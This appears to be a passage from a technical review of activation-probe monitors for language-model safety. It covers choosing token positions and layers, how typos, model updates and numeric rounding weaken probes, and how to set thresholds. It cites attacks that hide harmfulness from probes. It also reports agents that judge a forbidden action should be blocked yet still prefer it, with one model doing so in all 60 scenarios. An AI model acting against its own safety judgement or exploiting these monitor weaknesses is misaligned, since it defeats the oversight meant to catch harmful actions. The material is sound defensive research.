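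Most harmful requests lead to a refusal and most harmless ones don't, so ordinary examples can't show whether a hidden state represents harmfulness or refusal. The researchers therefore checked which group of ordinary examples each of the models' mistakes resembled.

| Mistake | Last token of the instruction | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a harmful request | Closer to harmful requests that the model refused | Closer to harmless requests that the model accepted |
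| Refusing a harmless request | Closer to harmless requests that the model accepted | Closer to harmful requests that the model refused |

Hidden states grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, while at the end of the prompt they grouped by what the model was about to do. A monitor that relies on the overall grouping at the end of the prompt could therefore miss harmful requests the model is about to carry out, which are the most important to catch. A trained probe might still detect harmfulness there, because it can use a small difference that barely affects the overall grouping.

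The two aims conflict when the user misspells the last word of a request. Of the neighbouring positions the researchers checked, activations grouped by harmfulness only at the last token of the instruction, which is then also the site of the error. Reading a few tokens later avoids the typo, but may pick up information about refusal instead of harmfulness. An experiment that reads misspelled requests at both positions would show which problem is worse.

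To check that the two kinds of information differ, Zhao and colleagues calculated a direction for each by taking the difference between the average hidden states of two groups. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the directions was only about 0.1. The researchers then asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

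The directions clearly have different effects, since they push the answer in opposite ways. The test is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because "no" is a kind of refusal and this direction could produce it whatever that judgement was.

The gap between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the two were most alike around layer 12 and separated in layers 20 to 28. It also found attacks that hid a request's harmfulness even at the end of the instruction, though signs of harm appeared once the model began its reply.

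That would favour another reading during the reply, but reading at a fixed point there might work less well than the analysis suggests. For each kind of attack, the researchers plotted the signal at the reply token where it was strongest, and a monitor could not identify that token in advance. Even at that token, one of the three kinds of attack gave only a moderate signal.

### Safety judgements in agents

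An AI agent deciding whether an action breaks the rules may combine the relevant information only at the end of the prompt. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave three models simulated office tasks with facts, rules and tools. In one version of each task, the model judged whether to allow or block a proposed action, and in the other it chose the next action itself.

The researchers trained probes on the judgement version and applied them unchanged to the action version. They mapped the results for every layer at the last token of the prompt and at points a quarter, half, three quarters and nine tenths of the way through it. In Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, the signal could be much weaker at the nine-tenths point than at the last token. Doda found the opposite for embedded requests. This may be because a harmful request is often recognisable by itself, while judging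 an agent's action requires combining facts from several parts of the prompt.

On types of scenario missing from the training data, the best layer in each model gave an AUC at the last token of 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral-Small-24B. A layer chosen in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

Detecting that an action is unsafe is also different from predicting that the agent will take it. In 60 test scenarios where the forbidden action could be carried out, Qwen judged that it should be blocked but still preferred it in 16, Mistral in 35 and Gemma in all 60. Pushing the hidden state towards a "block" judgement reliably changed the judgement, but at the standard strength it changed the preference for the action only 1.0–3.6% as much as a push along a direction derived from the action choice itself. Even when a monitor finds the information for a correct judgement,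 the agent may not act on it.

### Reading at two points

The best reading point depends on what the monitor must detect. The end of the instruction may suit a probe for harmful requests, while the end of the prompt may suit a probe for refusals or for an agent's rule-breaking. A developer who needs to detect several of these could read at more than one point, but a second reading brings its own false alarms. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever either probe does, then

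false alarms = F₁ + F₂ − F₁₂

F₁ and F₂ are the two probes' false alarm rates, and F₁₂ is the share of benign messages that both flag. If each probe has a 1% false alarm rate and a flag from either one raises an alarm, the combined rate is between 1%, when they flag the same benign messages, and 2%, when they never flag the same one. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms, but the pair then misses everything that either probe misses.

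Whether a second reading is worthwhile depends on how many malicious messages it catches that the first misses. Suppose one probe catches 85% of malicious messages at a 1% false-alarm rate and 82% at 0.5%. Adding a second probe and setting both to 0.5% keeps the combined false-alarm rate at or below 1%. The first probe then misses 18% of malicious messages, and the second has to catch at least a sixth of those to match the 85% that the first catches alone at 1%.

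In Doda's results for Llama, adding the last-token probe to the trajectory model would have caught almost no more embedded requests and raised many more false alarms. Flagging whatever either one flagged would have caught 886 of the 900 embedded requests, about three more than the trajectory model alone, but it would also have flagged at least 23.0% of the harmless questions instead of 9.5%. Stricter thresholds might improve this tradeoff.

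Each reading also needs its own threshold. Chen and colleagues moved a probe between the two versions of their tasks. In one test on Qwen, the probe still ranked safe and unsafe cases perfectly (AUC 1.000), but with its old threshold it averaged only 50% accuracy across the two classes. A new threshold, set with 24 examples, raised this to 97%. Reading at a different token position could shift the scores in a similar way.

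Another option is to train one probe to combine readings from many tokens and layers into a single score. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) tested such probes on toxic messages. The best one reached an F1 score of 84.5, compared with 77.8 for a method that uses only the model's output scores. (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms.) The probe also had a more flexible design, so reading more positions may not explain the whole gain.

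The second reading could be a probe that detects damage and sends misspelled messages to a slower, more careful check instead of raising an alarm itself. A false alarm would then use some computing time but wouldn't block a user. If 9% of messages contain spelling errors, as in the WhatsApp study, a perfect damage detector would send roughly one ordinary message in eleven to that check.

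## How should someone choose and test a reading point?

Developers have to choose the reading point before the monitor receives any messages, without knowing where the typos will fall. A small team can choose by training a monitor at each of several candidate points and comparing how many malicious messages each one catches at the same false alarm rate. The team can shorten the list of candidates by measuring how far typos move the hidden states, but it shouldn't use that measurement to make the final choice.

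### What the monitor must detect

The team first has to write down what the monitor should detect, because the best reading point depends on it. A harmful request, a request the model is about to fulfil and an instruction hidden in an email also need different labels. The team also has to decide what an alarm will do, because far fewer false alarms are acceptable if it blocks the user than if it only triggers a second check.

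### Building the test messages

Each test message needs a clean version and several damaged ones with the same label. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), which compares two training algorithms, creates typos by swapping neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, adding a random one or replacing one with a neighbouring key's letter, at five levels of severity. The typos go into the raw text before tokenization, and every option is tested on the same damaged examples.

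That recipe doesn't change punctuation, so the team should add messages with wrong and missing final punctuation. The team should also add typos in the last word, typos in every second word, and real messages from its own users if it has them. All versions of a message and its near-duplicates must stay together in either the training or the test data. Near-duplicates are common in public datasets, and Fomin found exact duplicates across datasets for 10.5% of prompts, all of them benign.

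The test should include typos that change the number of tokens. A third version, spelled correctly but split into extra tokens, can serve as a control, as in Tsuji and colleagues' experiments. Jain and colleagues set the rates of typos and unusual token splits separately, which allows testing each at several strengths.

Next, a person or a separate language model should compare a sample of the pairs and remove those whose meaning has changed. The team should also run the monitored model on both versions, and on the clean version twice to see how much its replies vary without typos. A pair with the same meaning should stay in the test even if the model's reply changed, because the monitor needs to catch cases where a typo makes the model comply with a harmful request.

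### Measuring how far the damage spreads

To compare hidden states, the team has to match tokens between the clean and corrupted versions. A typo that splits a word into extra tokens shifts the position of every later word, so "swan" is the third token in "a young swan" but the fourth in "a youneg swan". Dropping such pairs, as Garg and Beck did, would remove a common kind of typo from the test. Counting back from the end solves the problem here, since "swan" is last in both versions. With several typos, the team can match the undamaged words one by one.

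It is easier to vary the position of the typo than the position of the reading. The team can place one typo 1, 3, 10 or 30 tokens before a fixed reading point, so that one probe per layer serves for every distance. For each layer and distance, it then records two numbers:

θ = angle between h and h′

Δz = w · (h′ − h)

As before, h and h′ are the clean and corrupted states and w is the probe's weight vector, so Δz is the change in the probe's score before it is converted to a 0–1 scale. The largest drops in the score matter more than the average drop because they cause most of the misses.

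A team may not need to test every layer at this stage. Garg and Beck patched only every fifth layer and the second-to-last. In the two models that Labiosa and colleagues checked, divergence followed nearly the same curve across layers on maths problems and on two broader sets of questions (correlation above 0.95), so a team may not have to repeat the screen for every kind of task.

Another quick screen, from *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, compares the average shift at a layer with the spread of the states:

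J = ‖mean(typo) − mean(clean)‖² / [spread(typo) + spread(clean)]

A high J marks a layer where typos push the states in a common direction. A low J is less informative, because large shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the mean.

### Why divergence should not decide

A hidden state can move a long way with little effect on the probe's score. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this for shifts caused by further training rather than by typos. They trained a probe on Mistral-7B, then trained the model further on different data. A short run on general instructions moved the average benign state by 28.9 units, almost at right angles to the probe's direction (cosine −0.0013). A run on safety data moved it by only 22.3 units, but further along the probe's direction (cosine 0.035).

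Multiplying length by cosine gives the movement along the probe's direction, about 0.04 units for the general data and 0.78 for the safety data. Although the safety data produced the shorter shift, it moved the states about 20 times as far along that direction. At the worst layer in each case, false alarms rose to 1.6 times their target after the general training and 10.5 times after the safety training.

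The hidden states can also look almost unchanged while many messages cross the threshold. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, CKA, a common similarity measure, was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, yet the probe's false alarm rate roughly tripled. CKA doesn't change when all the states shift by the same amount, but such a shift can push many benign messages over a fixed threshold.

The same applies to single messages. If a message scores 0.2 above the threshold, a change of −0.3 makes the monitor miss it, but a message that scores 5 above the threshold is still flagged after a change of −3.

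Testing the probes directly is also fast, so saving time is a poor reason to choose a layer by an indirect measure. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026), computing a validation loss for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B took about 30 seconds on average, compared with 10 seconds for the fastest alternative.

### Comparing the monitors

The comparison should include at least these monitors:

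- a linear probe at the final token of the user's message
- the same probe trained on messages with errors
- a linear probe after a fixed suffix, with several lengths and wordings
- a probe after the suffix that has also trained on errors
- an average over the last 16 tokens
- the attention, MultiMax and rolling-means rules over the whole message

Each reading point needs its own monitor, trained on the same messages as the others. Varying the suffix length would show how much distance matters. If a team also wants to read the model's reply, the last token may be a poor place to do it. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* reports that noise at the end of the reply often degrades readings taken there, and that cutting the reply after its first sentence improved every detector tested.

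Testing eight monitors at each of 32 layers would take 256 tests. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses fewer by first testing one simple probe, averaged over tokens, at different layers. It then tries other designs only at the five layers that work best on unfamiliar kinds of data. With eight monitors, this would take 32 + 5 × 8 = 72 tests. The best layer for a probe that averages over tokens may not be the best for one that reads a single token, so the last layer is worth adding to the five.

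David and colleagues reset the threshold for each kind of error, but a deployed monitor doesn't know which errors a message contains. The team should set one threshold per monitor, using benign messages with a realistic mix of errors, and then record the catch rate and actual false alarm rate for each kind. They can then reset the threshold for each kind as a diagnostic. If this restores the catch rate at 1% false alarms, the monitor's ranking of messages was intact and only the threshold was wrong.

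Setting a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate requires many benign messages. With 1,000 of them, the threshold depends on about the ten highest scores, and the true false-positive rate could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%. With 10,000, the usual range narrows to about 0.9–1.1%. With 1,000 malicious messages, a catch rate of 85% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a half-point difference between two monitors may be due to chance.

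### Testing on unfamiliar datasets

The team should then leave each dataset out of training in turn and test the probe on it. In four models, Fomin found that probe AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher on datasets represented in training than on those left out. The datasets should vary in attack type and formatting. The team should also leave similar datasets out together. The probe recognised 71% of harmful requests when Fomin left out two sets of them separately, but only 45% when the whole category was missing from training.

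A result for one model may not hold for another. Fomin's probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, but the one for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Picking the best of many monitors by their test scores also makes the chosen monitor look better than it is. The team should therefore set aside one or two datasets and use them only once, to test the final choice.

### An example with a million messages

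Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are malicious. At a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor flags 9,990 of the 999,000 benign messages. Reviewing these at one minute each would take a person about 166 hours.

The table applies David and colleagues' catch rates to this service. In the rows with errors, every message has a few errors near its end.

| Data | Monitor | Catch rate | Malicious messages missed | Share of alarms that are correct |
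|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no errors | End marker | 97.4% | 26 | 8.9% |
| Familiar, errors | End marker | 85.4% | 146 | 7.9% |
| Familiar, errors | After suffix | 98.65% | about 14 | 9.0% |
| Unfamiliar, no errors | After suffix | 47.2% | 528 | 4.5% |
| Unfamiliar, errors | After suffix | 42.7% | 573 | 4.1% |
| Unfamiliar, errors | End marker | 35.4% | 646 | 3.4% |
| Unfamiliar, errors | Attention rule | 47.7% | 523 | 4.6% |

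On familiar data, the suffix is clearly worth adding because it reduces misses from 146 to about 14. The benefit is smaller if fewer messages contain errors. If only 9% do, as in the WhatsApp study, the ordinary probe would miss about 37 malicious messages and the suffix probe about 8.

On unfamiliar data, the suffix probe misses 528 malicious messages even without typos, and typos add only 45. Eliminating the effect of typos would therefore help much less than broader training data or a second monitor that catches different attacks. The attention rule is also a reasonable alternative on this data. It misses 50 fewer messages than the suffix probe when there are typos, but seven datasets are too few to establish that it is clearly better.

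### When the model changes

A probe is trained on one version of a model, and updating the model can make the probe unreliable. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models in up to twelve ways without retraining the probes. The probes read the last prompt token at six layers. Each was trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or requests the model should refuse. With five probes for each combination of model, layer, and detection target, there were 2,520 tests across the updates.

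| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (using fewer bits per number) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA (LoRA on a quantized model) | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Large drops were most common in probes for personal information (57% of tests) and least common in probes for requests the model should refuse (8%). Retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases tested. Retraining recovered less in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), where reinforcement learning on coding tasks lowered an unchanged probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714, and a probe retrained at each stage still fell to 0.792.

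After a model update, a probe's old threshold may produce a very different false alarm rate even if the AUC barely changes. Shire and Kim ran 18 tests across 16 public model updates, keeping the probe and its 1% threshold fixed. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one, while the AUC never changed by more than 0.006.

The false-alarm rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the original Mistral-7B was replaced by its instruction-trained version. In the million-message example, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 9,990. Updating the instruction-trained model from version 0.1 to 0.2 instead lowered the catch rate, from 73.8% to 36.5%, which would raise the number of missed malicious messages from 262 to 635.

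Nine of the ten rises came from updates to base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. A service that moves from one chat model to another may see smaller changes, but the fall in the catch rate came from an update of that kind.

A team can detect most of these changes by keeping its benign test messages and counting how many exceed the old threshold after an update. Across 156 tests at different layers, this count flagged 94% of the cases in which the false alarm rate had doubled or halved, while a check for large drops in AUC flagged only 2%. The count also cleared 89% of the remaining cases.

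Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored benign messages brought false alarms back to within 2% of their target on average. The stored messages have to be benign, because ten high-scoring malicious ones would push the threshold above every benign message. The team also needs to retest on malicious messages, because the reset doesn't guarantee the old catch rate. In the Mistral-7B case with the largest rise, the catch rate was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

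Duan also tried realignment, which maps the updated model's hidden states back to the old ones using prompts that both versions have processed. Realignment repaired all 111 degraded cases, where a case counted as repaired if it regained half the lost AUC or reached an AUC above 0.70. When Shire and Kim tested similar maps with the old threshold, the false alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one fitting method and in 13 of 27 with another. A team that uses realignment should therefore also reset the threshold.

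The best layer may change less than the probe's weights. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found the same best layer in the base and chat versions of every model family it tested. Retraining the probe at the old reading point is therefore a sensible first step. The full set of typo tests comes next, because neither Duan nor Shire and Kim tested misspelled text.

### When the serving setup changes

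The same model can also produce slightly different hidden states for the same message, because computers round as they add, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of messages a processor handles at once.

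*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using batches of 4, 8 and 16 messages and three number formats. The 768 probes were trained to recognise spam or the sentiment of film reviews. The table shows how often a probe changed its verdict on the same message between two setups. The last two columns separate cases by whether the model wrote the same tokens at every position checked.

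| Where the probe reads | All messages | Same reply tokens | Different reply tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| Reply token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| Reply token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| Reply token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Rounding rarely changes the probe's verdict directly, but it can change which word the model writes next. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size led to a different twentieth token in 25% of replies. In the 32-bit format, changing the batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons. These results favour reading the prompt over the reply. A fixed suffix should have the same advantage because its text never varies, though Khatri did not test one.

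Overall accuracy hides most of these changes. At reply token 20, 2.76% of verdicts changed but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points, because about as many verdicts became correct as became wrong. A team should therefore run its test messages through two production setups and compare the verdicts for each message. Safety monitors may be less stable than Khatri's probes, since spam and sentiment are fairly easy to recognise and production batches can be much larger than 16.

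In float16, another 16-bit format, Gemma-3-4B's numbers became too large to represent, and every hidden state from the middle of the model onwards was invalid. In most programming languages, comparing an invalid number with a threshold returns "false", so a simple monitor reading those states would never raise an alarm. The software should check for invalid numbers and treat them as an error.

### Signs of a bad choice

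Several results should make a team reconsider its reading point, even if the main test went well:

- The AUC is stable but the catch rate falls. After Duan's updates, the probes for harmful requests lost a median of only 0.024 in AUC but 10 points of catch rate at 1% false alarms.
- The advantage over other monitors disappears on datasets left out of training, or comes from a single large dataset.
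- A small move changes the result a lot. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's probe caught 99.9% of InjecAgent attacks at the end marker but only 72.1% four tokens later.
- One benign source causes most of the false alarms. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, David and colleagues' ordinary probe flagged 93% of an unfamiliar set of harmless requests to use software tools, while the attention rule flagged 0.5%.
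- The monitor copes with typos in the middle of a message but not in the last word, or only with typos that leave the token count unchanged.
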